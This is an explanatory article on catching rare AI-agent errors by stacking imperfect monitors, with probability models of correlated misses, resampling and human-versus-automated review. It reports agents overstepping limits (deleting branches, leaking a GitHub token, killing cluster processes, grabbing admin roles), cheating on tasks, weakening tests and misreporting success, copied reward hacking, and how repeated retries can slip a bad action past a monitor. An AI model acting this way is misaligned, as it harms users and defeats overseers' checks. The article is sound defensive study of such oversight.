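# Catching rare AI agent errors with repeated checks, differing monitors and resampling

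## The claim that many imperfect checks can replace one near-perfect check

An AI agent is an AI model that uses tools to take actions such as editing files, running commands, querying databases and sending messages, often for long stretches with nobody watching each one. In software, an action is usually a tool call, which is a single command or request that the model issues and a computer carries out. Nearly all of an agent's actions are harmless, but an agent that takes millions of them will sometimes delete the wrong data or send a file to the wrong place, and some of those mistakes are hard or impossible to undo.

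Developers therefore put monitors around their agents. A monitor is anything that examines an action and either flags it or lets it pass. It can be a second AI model, a fixed rule, a software test or a person. All monitors miss some bad actions. One way to reduce misses is to build a near-perfect monitor, which is hard. Another is to use several mediocre monitors and rely on them to miss different things, so that a bad action gets through only when all of them fail at once. Whether this works as well as elementary probability suggests depends on assumptions about agents and monitors that are easy to overlook.

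### What agents get wrong, and how a monitor checks them

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives examples from the AI company's internal log of errors by Claude Code, its coding agent. In one case, the agent misread an instruction and deleted remote branches, which are lines of work stored in the server copy of a software project. In another, it uploaded an engineer's login token for the code-hosting site GitHub to an internal computing cluster. It also attempted migrations, which restructure a database, on a production database that was in live use. Anthropic attributes all three errors to overeagerness, because the agent was trying to help but took a step the user had not intended. It distinguishes these from honest mistakes, where the agent misjudges how far the consequences reach, for instance by mistaking a shared resource for a test copy. Neither kind involves an attacker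 or an agent with aims of its own.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes two larger near misses. In a long session, an agent tried to kill processes across roughly two thousand pods, the units in which a cluster runs its programs, and queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of GPUs. Another agent, asked to set up read-only access to billing data, tried to use a role with full administrative control. A monitor stopped both before anything ran.

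That monitor first uses software to sort the proposed actions. File reads and searches pass without a check because they change nothing, and edits inside the project folder pass because the user can review them later through version control. Shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project go to a second AI model, which receives the user's messages and the agent's actions and decides whether to allow or block. If it blocks an action, the agent gets the reason and tries another approach. A bad edit inside the project folder never reaches the second model, so a fair error count for the whole system has to include it as a miss.

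Other monitors work after the action, as when a colleague reviews finished code or a program scans yesterday's logs. A late check can still be very useful if somebody can reverse the action. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that only 0.8% of 998,481 sampled tool calls by agents built on the company's models were apparently irreversible actions, such as emailing a customer. A Claude model estimated that figure by judging each call separately, with little information about the surrounding system. Bad actions are also unlikely to be representative of all actions. The errors in Anthropic's own log lean towards deletions and disclosures, for which a check beforehand is far more useful than one afterwards.

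### Miss rate, false alarm rate and base rate

A monitor's miss rate, or false negative rate, is the share of bad actions that it lets pass, and its false alarm rate, or false positive rate, is the share of acceptable actions that it flags. Anthropic measured a miss rate of 17% for its monitor on 52 real overeager actions and a false alarm rate of 0.4% on 10,000 ordinary tool calls. Because almost all actions are acceptable, false alarms can easily outnumber misses despite their lower rate.

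The number of bad actions to catch depends on the base rate, the share of all actions that are bad before any check, which differs enormously between models. The AI security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026, and one of the tracker's tests measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. The tracker lists 20 models, and a model's score on this test is the share of its runs with cheating, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. At the high end, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

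Cheating is a wider category than accident, but it includes cases much like the entries in Anthropic's log. Faisal describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared cache and deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using. The confidence intervals are wide (1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5, which scored 4.1%), so small differences in rank mean little, but the gap between the best and worst models in this test is meaningful. If the same monitors, with the same miss rate, checked both models, they would miss nearly eighty times as many bad runs from the worst.

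Rates in ordinary work are lower, but they also vary. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, used an AI model to grade 8,600 real coding sessions for the research organisation Transluce. Counting only instances that were flagrant or had serious consequences, agents in sessions from a public dataset weakened tests or review without permission in 1.9% of cases and misrepresented their success in 1.8%. In Transluce's own sessions, the figures were 0.0% and 0.1%. A base rate from one workplace may therefore be badly wrong for another.

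These are all rates per run or per session, and the rate per action is much smaller. If one action in 10,000 is bad and a run has 100 actions, about one run in 100 contains a bad action. One in 10,000 is therefore a reasonable figure for a worked example, but it has not been measured.

### One million actions

Suppose an agent takes one million actions and one in 10,000 is bad, which makes 100 bad actions. A monitor that misses 20% of them, slightly worse than the 17% above, catches 80 and leaves 20.

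The any-flag rule stops an action if at least one monitor flags it. Under this rule, a second monitor with the same miss rate as the first catches 80% of the 20 bad actions that remained and leaves 4, provided the monitors' misses are independent. Independence means that one monitor missing a bad action doesn't change the probability that the other misses it too. Each further monitor of this kind divides the remainder by five. For N actions, a base rate b, and k independent monitors that each have miss rate m, the expected number of bad actions that get through is N × b × mᵏ. The factor mᵏ is the joint miss rate, the share of bad actions that every monitor misses.

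| Monitors | Joint miss rate | Bad actions missed, on average | Chance that at least one gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20 | nearly 100% |
| 2 | 4% | 4 | 98% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 0.8 | 55% |
| 4 | 0.16% | 0.16 | 15% |
| 5 | 0.032% | 0.032 | 3% |

With three monitors, the expected number of missed bad actions is 0.8, but the chance that at least one gets through is still better than even. With five, an operator would expect about one miss in every 31 repeats of the million-action exercise. A single monitor would have to catch 99.968% of bad actions to do as well. The argument is appealing because five monitors that each catch 80% seem much easier to obtain.

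The result depends on the any-flag rule, because a second check reduces misses only if it can stop an action that the first let through. Anthropic's monitor makes two passes, but the second examines only what the first flagged and can overrule it. The second pass is meant to remove false alarms. It cut them from 8.5% to 0.4%, but the miss rate on the 52 overeager actions rose from 6.6% to 17%.

Independence matters just as much. In an early comment on an online AI safety forum, one user illustrated this with a toy model of three safety measures, each with a 60% chance of preventing harm in an accident, where one success is enough. If the measures fail independently, the chance of staying safe is 1 − 0.4³, or about 94%. If their failures are perfectly correlated, it is 60%, and the second and third measures add nothing. The commenter therefore favored working on very different kinds of measures,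 such as confining a system and limiting its side effects, because their failures seemed fairly independent of a failure to teach the system human values. The comment included no measurements of how often such measures fail together.

In the million-action example, perfect correlation would leave 20 missed actions no matter how many monitors the operator used. Real sets of monitors would presumably miss between 0.032 and 20, a more than 600-fold range, and the multiplication alone is not enough to determine where in that range they fall.

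### The premises

The argument for many imperfect checks therefore needs more than a formula. It has four premises:

1. Each monitor catches a fair share of every kind of error.
2. The monitors' misses are at most weakly correlated.
3. False alarms stay affordable as monitors are added.
4. A flag leads to a safe outcome.

If all four premises hold, a few mediocre monitors can bring the number of harmful actions close to zero. The next sections test them.

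The first premise includes the words "every kind" because an average miss rate can hide a blind spot, a class of bad actions that a monitor misses however many times it checks. Suppose all the monitors share a blind spot that covers 5 of the 100 bad actions. Each monitor can still have an overall miss rate of 20% if it misses these 5 and about 16% of the other 95. Five such monitors together would leave 5 bad actions undetected, while the simple calculation gives 0.032. The operator could not detect this problem from the overall miss rate.

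The second premise rules out correlated errors, and a shared blind spot is an extreme case of these. Error correlation measures how much two monitors miss the same items, on a scale from −1 to 1. For two yes-or-no outcomes, 0 means that they are independent. Monitors can have positive error correlation even when there is no type of bad action that both always miss, because some bad actions are harder to recognise and most monitors do worse on those. Developers can try to choose or build decorrelated monitors, which tend to miss different bad actions, but how far they succeed is an empirical question.

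The any-flag rule accumulates the monitors' false alarms as well as their catches. In the example, 999,900 of the million actions are acceptable. A monitor with a 0.4% false alarm rate flags about 4,000 of these and correctly flags about 80 unacceptable ones. Each additional monitor adds its own false alarms, which a person or another system has to handle.

The fourth premise gets the least attention and may deserve more, because catching a bad action does not settle what happens next. Claude Code's agent looks for a safer path after a block, and after three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the decision goes to the user. This safeguard is weaker than it sounds. Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts, and in a controlled test, paid testers stopped far fewer dangerous commands than the automated monitor did. Retries also work against the operator, because the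 action can run if the monitor passes it even once. If an agent proposes the same bad action three times to a monitor with a 20% miss rate, and each verdict is independent of the last, the probability that the action gets through is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%.

An error can also spread after it is caught. In experiments on teams of AI agents, *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) found that 34% of agents cheated on a task after seeing a teammate's cheat that an AI reviewer had rejected. This figure does not carry over to accidental errors, because those agents were copying a shortcut. But accidental errors might spread in the same way where agents build on a shared record, so flagging a bad action may not be enough if other agents can still see it.

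### Detection over a run and repeated looks at one action

In *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025), the computer scientist Boaz Barak makes a related argument that detection is more important than prevention. He cites a saying of his former colleague Butler Lampson that alarms, not locks, keep burglars out of houses. Barak is mainly concerned with misuse. Someone who wants help with a weapon can keep rephrasing a refused question until one version works, but under a system of detection they must escape notice in every query. Barak adds that detection permits lower thresholds for raising a flag, because a flag that only starts an investigation does not degrade the service for honest users, and that it lets developers learn about new risks from real use before those risks cause large-scale damage. He also expects safety to require defence in depth, which engineers often picture as slices of Swiss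 cheese, where trouble gets through only if the holes in every slice line up.

Much of this applies to accidents too, but the point about escaping notice in every query applies only in part. Suppose a monitor checks each query once, with a 20% miss rate and independent misses. A person who needs ten queries goes unnoticed with probability 0.2¹⁰, about one in ten million. An agent can delete the wrong database in one action, which the monitor misses one time in five, and checking later queries can't prevent the loss.

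Checking many actions once each therefore differs from checking one action many times, even though both calculations use the same powers of 0.2. If a run contains three separate bad actions and each gets one independent check, the monitor notices at least one of them with probability 1 − 0.2³, or 99.2%, which is excellent for learning that the run has gone wrong. It stops all three with probability 0.8³, or 51%, which is poor if any one of them would do the damage. As runs get longer and contain more bad actions, the monitor becomes more likely to notice at least one and less likely to stop them all.

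A monitor can also examine a run as a whole. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes runs in which each step could look acceptable although the sequence led to a result that nobody would have approved. Checking the individual steps more times is unlikely to help much, because the fault lies in their combination. OpenAI added a monitor that follows the entire run and can pause it for the user to inspect. When the company replayed a small set of earlier situations with its new safeguards, they caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged all the remaining misses to be low severity. In one of them, the agent responded to hung commands by trying to kill every process it had permission to kill, but the kill command timed out before it took effect.

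To be useful for a single irreversible action, redundancy has to mean several checks before the action runs. These checks can come from different monitors. Developers can also use resampling, which draws a new output from the agent for the same situation to compare with the first or replace it. The simplest option is to ask the same monitor the same question again, which can help because an AI monitor does not always return the same verdict. Cursor, a company that makes a coding tool, runs its own monitor repeatedly on identical test cases to find unstable ones, such as a case that it allows six times and blocks four. If that case were a bad action, five independent checks under the any-flag rule would stop it with probability 1 − 0.6⁵, or 92%. Repeating the check does not help with a bad action that the monitor allows every time.

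## Repeating the same monitor on the same action

Running the same monitor again is the simplest form of redundancy, because the developer needs no second model or second set of instructions. But the formula from the million-action example is least reliable here. It raises the monitor's overall miss rate to the power k, which assumes every bad action is equally easy to miss. In practice, a monitor might almost always catch the deletion of a production database but hardly ever catch an upload to the wrong storage folder.

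Let m(x) be the probability that the monitor misses bad action x in one check. If each check draws fresh randomness, the checks of x are independent, and all k of them miss it with probability m(x)ᵏ. The joint miss rate is the average of m(x)ᵏ over all bad actions. The basic calculation averages m(x) first and then raises the result to the power k. For two or more checks, this gives a figure that is too low unless m(x) is the same for every bad action. For example, if the monitor misses one action 0% of the time and another 40% of the time, its average miss rate is 20%. Two checks both miss the first action 0% of the time and the second 16% of the time, an average of 8%, but the basic calculation gives 4%.

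### Why repetition works for randomised algorithms

Computer scientists have long used repeated imperfect checks successfully. The standard example is the Miller–Rabin test, which programs use to decide whether a large number is prime. Composite (non-prime) numbers correspond to bad actions. To test an odd number n, the program writes n − 1 as 2ˢ × d with d odd, picks a random base a, and finds the remainder of aᵈ after division by n. It then squares that remainder up to s − 1 times, taking the remainder after division by n each time. If n is prime, the sequence of remainders either starts with 1 or contains n − 1. Any other result proves that n is composite.

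For any composite number, at most a quarter of the bases let it pass, so the test with k random bases misses it with probability at most 4⁻ᵏ. After 20 rounds that is less than one in a trillion. Primes always pass, so the extra rounds add no false alarms.

The guarantee holds for any mix of numbers the program receives, because m(x) is at most 1/4 for every composite number, so the average of m(x)ᵏ cannot exceed (1/4)ᵏ. The simpler Fermat test has no such bound. It only checks whether aⁿ⁻¹ leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by n, and certain composites, the Carmichael numbers, pass with every base that shares no factor with them. If a Carmichael number has only large prime factors, almost every base shares no factor with it, so repeating the test barely reduces the chance of missing it.

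Miller–Rabin also needs a fresh base each time. The number 2,047 is 23 × 89, but it passes with base 2 no matter how many times the test is repeated. An AI monitor that checks the same action again falls somewhere between these cases, because its training, instructions and input stay the same and only the randomness in its output changes. No known theorem caps m(x) for every bad action.

### A few errors that the monitor nearly always misses

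Suppose a monitor has a 12% chance of missing an error in 90% of cases, and a 92% chance in the other 10%. Its overall miss rate is 0.9 × 0.12 + 0.1 × 0.92, or 20%, as in the million-action example. After five checks of the same action, it still misses 0.9 × 0.12⁵ + 0.1 × 0.92⁵, or 6.6%, of errors. This is about 200 times the 0.032% that the basic calculation gives.

Of the 100 bad actions, 90 are easy to catch and ten are hard. The monitor misses 20 on the first look, of which about 11 are easy and 9 are hard. It misses 49% of those 20 on the second look and 81% of what remains on the third. By the fifth look, nearly all the remaining errors are hard ones, and each further look catches only about 8% of them. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (Han, 2026) describes this as a survivorship effect, because an error that has escaped several looks is likely to be one that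 the monitor is bad at recognising. To reach a miss rate of 0.032%, this monitor would need 69 looks instead of five.

If the monitor missed the hard errors every time, they would be a blind spot, and the joint miss rate could not fall below 10%. An operator can't tell from a few looks whether such a blind spot exists. Han simulated 4,000 errors in two versions, one where 10% of them always escaped and one where the same 10% escaped each look 97% of the time. The two sets of records were nearly indistinguishable at five looks per error and clearly differed only at 50. The difference hardly affects safety at five looks, but it greatly affects any extrapolation from five looks to a hundred.

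### Miss rates that vary continuously

Real errors are unlikely to fall into two neat groups. The beta distribution is a common model for a spread of probabilities, and it can be narrow, broad or concentrated near 0 and 1. With parameters a and b, its density at a miss rate m is proportional to mᵃ⁻¹(1 − m)ᵇ⁻¹, and its mean is a/(a + b).

The joint miss rate follows from asking which errors are still present after j looks. An error with miss rate m survives j looks with probability mʲ, so the density among the survivors is the original density multiplied by mʲ. That is again a beta distribution, with a + j in place of a, and its mean is (a + j)/(a + b + j). This mean is the probability that the next look misses as well. Multiplying these probabilities for all k looks gives the joint miss rate:

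a/(a + b) × (a + 1)/(a + b + 1) × … × (a + k − 1)/(a + b + k − 1)

The spread of m(x) also determines the error correlation between two looks. If the average miss rate is μ, the probability that both looks miss an action is the average of m(x)², which is μ² plus the variance of m(x). The error correlation is that variance divided by μ(1 − μ). For a beta distribution, it equals 1/(a + b + 1).

With μ = 0.2 and a correlation of 0.2, for example, a is 0.8 and b is 3.2. The share of errors that all five looks miss is then 0.2 × 0.36 × 0.467 × 0.543 × 0.6, or 1.1%. The table compares this with other cases in which the monitor also misses 20% of errors on one look.

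| Looks | Same miss rate for every error | Beta, correlation 0.05 | Beta, correlation 0.2 | Beta, correlation 0.4 | Mixture of easy and hard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4% | 4.8% | 7.2% | 10.4% | 9.8% |
| 5 | 0.032% | 0.14% | 1.1% | 3.9% | 6.6% |
| 10 | 0.00001% | 0.0017% | 0.19% | 1.8% | 4.3% |
| Looks needed for 0.032% | 5 | 7 | 19 | about 300 | 69 |

Even a correlation of 0.05 between checks makes the chance that all five miss an error more than four times as high as it would be if the checks were independent.

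Under a beta distribution, the joint miss rate still tends to zero, because no error has a miss rate of exactly 1, but it falls slowly. Each factor in the product equals 1 − b/(a + b + j), so the logarithm of the product is roughly −b times a sum of terms 1/(a + b + j), which grows like the logarithm of k. The joint miss rate therefore shrinks in proportion to k⁻ᵇ. At a correlation of 0.4, b is 1.2, and doubling a large number of looks divides the miss rate by only about 2.3, whereas in the basic calculation it squares the miss rate.

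The same pattern appears in data on repeated problem solving. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) examined earlier experiments in which a model attempted each problem many times and one correct attempt counted as success. On each of 128 mathematics problems, the chance that every attempt failed fell exponentially with the number of attempts, as expected when attempts are independent. The average over all the problems fell only as a power of the number of attempts, because there was a small group of problems that the model solved very rarely. They proved that, under mild conditions, a power law appears exactly when the density of single-attempt success rates follows a power law near zero.

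The same algebra applies to a monitor, with catching an error in place of solving a problem. After many checks, the share of errors still missed depends mostly on how many errors the monitor almost never catches, and little on its average performance. If every error has at least some fixed chance of being caught on each check, that share again falls exponentially, as with Miller–Rabin. The data from Schaeffer and colleagues cannot show whether monitors have the kind of tail they found in problem solving.

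An operator can estimate the correlation by running the monitor only twice on each of a set of known bad actions and counting how many it misses both times. If each run misses 200 out of 1,000 and both runs miss the same 72, the correlation is (0.072 − 0.04)/0.16, or 0.2. In Han's simulations, two runs per error gave an estimate of 0.27 when the true value was 0.30. Han advises using errors from the system that the monitor will check, because a monitor can do well on errors from other sources and still do badly on that system's errors.

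However, the share of errors missed after two looks does not determine the share missed after five. The mixture of easy and hard errors has a correlation of 0.36. A beta distribution with the same mean and correlation also leaves 9.8% of errors uncaught after two looks, but after five it leaves 3.2%, half as much as the mixture. Han knew of no measurement of this correlation for a real model and its verifier, and tested the theory only on synthetic data.

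### How often model judges change their verdict

The closest evidence comes from model judges, which are AI models that grade answers or pick the better of two. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, had 16 judges compare each pair of answers three to five times. They set the temperature, which controls the randomness in a model's choice of words, to 0. The judges' mean agreement with themselves, where 1 is perfect, was 0.943 on a benchmark of human preferences and 0.911 on a harder benchmark with objectively correct answers.

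Norman and colleagues cite earlier studies in which judges repeated their verdict more than 95% of the time at temperature 0, but as little as 70% of the time at temperature 1, where sampling is more random. One of these studies, *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025), found low self-consistency even with identical prompts and settings, although newer and larger models did better.

These percentages imply error correlations if they also hold for a monitor's verdicts on bad actions. Two looks at action x disagree with probability 2m(x)(1 − m(x)), which averages 2μ(1 − μ)(1 − ρ) over all bad actions, where ρ is the correlation. For a monitor with a 20% miss rate, independent looks would disagree on 32% of bad actions. If the monitor repeats its verdict 95% of the time, its looks disagree on only 5%, so the correlation is about 0.84, and under the beta model five looks all miss 15%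 of bad actions. If it repeats its verdict 70% of the time, the correlation is about 0.06 and five looks all miss 0.18%.

A developer who sets the temperature to 0 to make a monitor reproducible therefore gives up most of the benefit of running it again. The 0.18% is probably too optimistic, though, because the 70% is the lowest figure in those studies and covers all kinds of items. A higher temperature might also make each check less accurate.

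An average rate of self-agreement also hides large differences between items. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two older OpenAI models judge 29 comparisons 50 times each. On average, 13.6% of verdicts differed from the majority verdict for that comparison. But about a third of the comparisons always got the same verdict, while 28% got a verdict that differed from the majority more than a fifth of the time. This kind of spread in m(x) makes the basic calculation fail. Yagubyan chose pairs of similar quality, which makes disagreement more likely, and shuffled the order of the answers between trials, so some of the changes reflect a preference for one position rather than chance. At temperature 0, the average share of differing verdicts fell from 13.3% to 2.8% for one judge and from 13.9% to 7.9% for the other.

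Not all inconsistency comes from random sampling. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) measured how unstable two Qwen3 models' preferences between pairs of answers were. On the harder set of questions, the smaller model's instability score stayed between 0.378 and 0.379 as the temperature rose from 0.1 to 0.9, so making the sampling more random had almost no effect on it.

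A stable verdict can be wrong. A monitor that misses one bad action 2% of the time and another 98% of the time is equally consistent on both. Qwen 3 8B was the most self-consistent judge that Norman and colleagues tested, scoring 0.992, but it also had the strongest position bias, with one position winning about 69% of its comparisons. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) tested this more directly by making small edits to the material being judged. Judges kept their verdict after 94.5% of the edits that should not have changed it, but changed it after only 31.9% of the edits that should have.

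Averaging several scores from the same monitor has the same limitation. In *Can LLMs Do Rocket Science?* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 20 solutions to a space-mission problem five times each. The reliability of its scores was 0.748 for a single run and 0.937 for the average of five. The average is much more repeatable, but it would be just as repeatable if the model overrated the same solutions every time.

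Rewording the question seems to change the verdict more than repeating it does. Yagubyan wrote a second prompt with the same meaning and tried both versions on ten comparisons. The majority verdict changed in 5 of 20 cases, even though each majority came from 20 trials. The sample is tiny, but a change in the majority means that the wording altered the underlying probability. Repeating the original prompt more times would only have measured the old probability more precisely. A developer who plans to run a monitor five times would do better to vary the wording, provided that none of the wordings is much worse than the others.

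### Repeated looks at mathematical proofs

Mathematical proofs offer a more direct test, because a flawed proof is more like a bad action than the weaker of two good answers is. In *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, Huang, Tang and colleagues (2025) had a model check the same proof several times at temperature 1 and rejected it if any check reported a flaw, which is the any-flag rule. Performance on 300 graded competition solutions rose steadily with the number of checks. A majority vote hardly helped, because it misses a flaw that only one check in five notices.

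The gain still fell well short of what independent checks would give. On the full set of 1,000 solutions, GPT-5-mini missed about 34% of flawed proofs in a single check, as calculated from the scores that Huang and colleagues report. It missed 18% when it checked the whole proof, then each half, then each quarter, so that up to three checks covered any given flaw. Three independent checks that each missed 34% would together miss about 4%. The comparison is rough because checking a quarter of a proof is a different task from checking the whole, though the smaller task is probably easier.

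The model rejected 15% of the proofs that human graders had marked correct, up from 8%, although a manual review found that some of the rejected proofs contained errors the graders had missed. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) uses the same rule and describes the same trade-off.

Huang and colleagues also found that checking smaller pieces of a proof was a better use of computing power than rechecking the whole. They had Gemini 3 Pro solve the six problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and revise each solution until it passed verification. The solutions earned 17 of 42 points when the whole proof was checked 12 times, and 22 points when progressively smaller pieces were checked, which took about three quarters as much computing power. Six problems are too few to measure the size of the advantage, but its direction makes sense, because a model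 asked a narrower question can often notice an error that it would otherwise almost always overlook.

### Successive steps of one run

A monitor's misses can be dependent even when it checks different actions in a run. Related errors often come from one misunderstanding, and the monitor reads the same user messages and much of the same history each time. If an agent mistakes a shared database for a test copy and nothing in the record corrects it, a monitor that makes the same mistake at step 10 will probably still make it at step 40.

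In the earlier example of a run with three bad actions, a monitor with independent checks detected at least one of them 99.2% of the time and stopped all three 51% of the time. If m(x) instead has the same value throughout a run, and the mixture of easy and hard errors from above applies to runs rather than single actions, the monitor detects at least one bad action in 92% of runs and stops all three in 61%. Dependence makes the monitor less likely to reveal that a run contains bad actions but more likely to stop all of them, because its misses are concentrated in a few runs. For the same reason, the chance that an agent gets a bad action through by proposing it three times falls from 49% to 39%.

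*VerifierBench* (2026) provides some evidence of such clustering, though it concerns false alarms. It tested programs that AI models had written to check whether an agent had completed a task. Between 87.9% and 96.0% of the wrongful rejections came from programs that rejected every test case for their task, good or bad, so it would be a serious mistake to treat those rejections as independent errors.

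*Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) studies the same issue in AI training, where one verifier grades a group of attempts at a single problem. Earlier mathematical models of verifier noise assumed that errors were independent. The paper instead uses the effective sample size, a measure from survey statistics that gives the number of independent observations that would be equally informative about an average. For n observations with correlation ρ, it is n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ). At a correlation of 0.2, ten bad steps from one run give as much information as about 3.6 independent ones. An operator who estimates a miss rate from 1,000 bad steps, ten from each of 100 runs, therefore has the equivalent of only about 360 independent steps.

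## Correlation between two monitors

A different monitor may catch errors that the first one nearly always misses, while checking again with the same monitor rarely does. The joint miss rate of two monitors depends only on each monitor's miss rate and the correlation between their misses, so calculating it requires no assumption about how difficulty varies between errors.

### The joint miss rate

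For each bad action, let M₁ be 1 if the first monitor misses it and 0 otherwise, and define M₂ likewise for the second monitor. The average of M₁ over all bad actions is the first monitor's miss rate, p₁, and the average of M₂ is the second's, p₂. The product M₁M₂ is 1 only when both monitors miss, so its average is the joint miss rate, J.

The covariance of two quantities is the average of their product minus the product of their averages, which here is J − p₁p₂. Since M₁ is always 0 or 1, it equals its own square, and its variance is p₁ − p₁², or p₁(1 − p₁). The correlation ρ is the covariance divided by the square root of the product of the two variances. Solving for J gives:

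J = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

The first term is the joint miss rate for independent monitors, and the second is the amount that correlation adds. Checking twice with one monitor is the special case where p₁ and p₂ are equal.

| Miss rate of each monitor | Joint miss rate, ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 27.5% | 32.5% |
| 20% | 4% | 5.6% | 8.8% |
| 5% | 0.25% | 0.73% | 1.7% |
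| 1% | 0.01% | 0.11% | 0.31% |

A given correlation matters more for better monitors. At a correlation of 0.1, two monitors that each miss half of all bad actions will both miss the same action 10% more often than independent monitors would, while two that each miss 1% will do so about 11 times as often. The joint miss rate is the sum of the rate expected under independence and a term due to correlation. The first shrinks with the square of the monitors' individual miss rate and the second shrinks roughly in proportion to it, so correlation accounts for nearly all the joint misses of good monitors.

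### The largest correlation that two miss rates allow

Two monitors cannot jointly miss more bad actions than the better one misses alone, so J is at most the smaller of p₁ and p₂. If one monitor misses 80% of bad actions and the other misses 60%, at least 40% must get past both, because the two shares add up to 140%, which is 40 points more than 100%. In general, J is at least p₁ + p₂ − 1 when that is positive, and otherwise at least zero.

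*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) gives the example of two models with error rates of 10% and 5%. If their errors were independent, both models would err together 0.5% of the time. With the same individual error rates, they could err together up to 5% of the time, which is ten times as often.

The upper limit also restricts ρ. If the 10% monitor in that example misses everything the 5% monitor misses, the overlap is as large as it can be, but ρ is only 0.69. ρ can reach 1 only if the two miss rates are equal, and when they are very unequal its maximum may be close to zero. So ρ can be small even when one monitor misses almost everything the other misses.

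For this reason Gorbett and colleagues also report ρ as a fraction of its largest possible value. For positive correlations, that fraction is (J − p₁p₂) / (min(p₁, p₂) − p₁p₂). If the first monitor has the lower miss rate, this equals 1 − a/b, where a is the share of the first monitor's misses that the second catches and b is the share of all bad actions that the second catches. The fraction is 0 if the second monitor catches the first one's misses as often as it catches other bad actions, and 1 if it catches none of those misses.

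### Human testers and automated review

Before Anthropic made automated review the default in Claude Code in August 2026, it compared the decisions of 1,053 professional testers with those of its automated monitor on the same commands. Anthropic hired the testers through a research vendor for a coding study. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous ran when a tester approved.

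The monitor blocked 937 commands and the testers blocked 143. The monitor alone blocked 800, and the testers alone blocked 6. The other entries in the table, including the 137 commands that both blocked, are calculated by subtraction.

| | Tester blocked | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Monitor allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

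The monitor missed 116 of 1,053 commands (11.0%), and the testers missed 910 (86.4%). If their misses had been independent, they would have missed about 100 of the same commands (0.110 × 0.864 × 1,053). They missed 110 of the same commands, so the joint miss rate was 10.4%, compared with 9.5% under independence. Dividing the difference by √(0.110 × 0.890 × 0.864 × 0.136) gives a correlation of 0.09.

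The correlation was 62% of 0.14, the highest value possible with these miss rates, so the two were further from independence than the low figure suggests. The testers caught 13.6% of all the dangerous commands but only 6 of the 116 (5%) that the monitor missed. Under the any-flag rule, the two together would have missed 110 commands, compared with 116 for the monitor alone and 910 for the testers alone.

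The testers added so little mainly because they caught only 13.6% of dangerous commands. Even if their misses had been independent of the monitor's, they would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands it missed, leaving 100. A reviewer who caught 80% of dangerous commands, with independent misses, would have left only 23. But if that reviewer's correlation with the monitor were also 62% of its maximum, they would catch just 30% of the monitor's misses and leave about 81. Making reviewers more attentive without reducing the correlation would therefore help much less than their overall catch rate suggests.

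The 62% is a rough figure because it depends on six commands. The 95% confidence interval for the testers' catch rate on commands the monitor missed is about 2% to 11%, so the correlation could be anywhere from roughly 20% to 85% of its maximum. This range assumes that the commands are separate observations. Anthropic doesn't say how many commands were distinct, and if many testers saw the same few, the uncertainty is greater.

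The testers also got worse during a session, blocking about 17% of dangerous commands early on but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This decline raises the human miss rate but does not explain the correlation, because the monitor's catch rate stayed flat. The overlap more likely comes from the commands, some of which were presumably harder to recognise as dangerous. At a catch rate of 5%, even a tester whose misses were independent of the monitor's would catch only about 6 of the 116 commands the monitor missed.

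The study is also limited because it is a company's test of its own product, and the testers worked in an artificial environment where none of their own projects were at risk. They knew they were being evaluated, though not on what. A developer whose own production database is at stake might read a prompt more carefully. The kind of question may matter too. In Anthropic's usage data, users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission prompts. People often reject plans for reasons unrelated to danger, so this is weak evidence that they would catch more bad actions at that stage, but it does suggest that they read plans more closely.

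Some evidence from real work is consistent with the experiment. Anthropic used a model to regrade sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety pipeline had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database, occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with automated review. However, the two groups may have involved different work, and the comparison covers only flagged sessions.

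Careful human review can still be useful. In its earlier engineering account, Anthropic acknowledges that automated review is arguably a step backwards for someone who checks every action carefully, and it still advises people to personally review high-stakes changes to production systems. The study measured how people respond to routine prompts, so it is a poor guide to what an engineer would catch when reviewing one important change.

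### A miss rate belongs to a kind of error

The monitor's 11% miss rate applies to clearly dangerous commands. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Code's monitor on less obvious errors, where the agent does more than the user authorised. In one task, a user asks an agent to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets, and the agent also deletes files that belong to someone else. Claude Code's monitor approved 13 of 24 such actions, or 54%. The monitors in two other coding agents, OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code, approved 93% and 80%.

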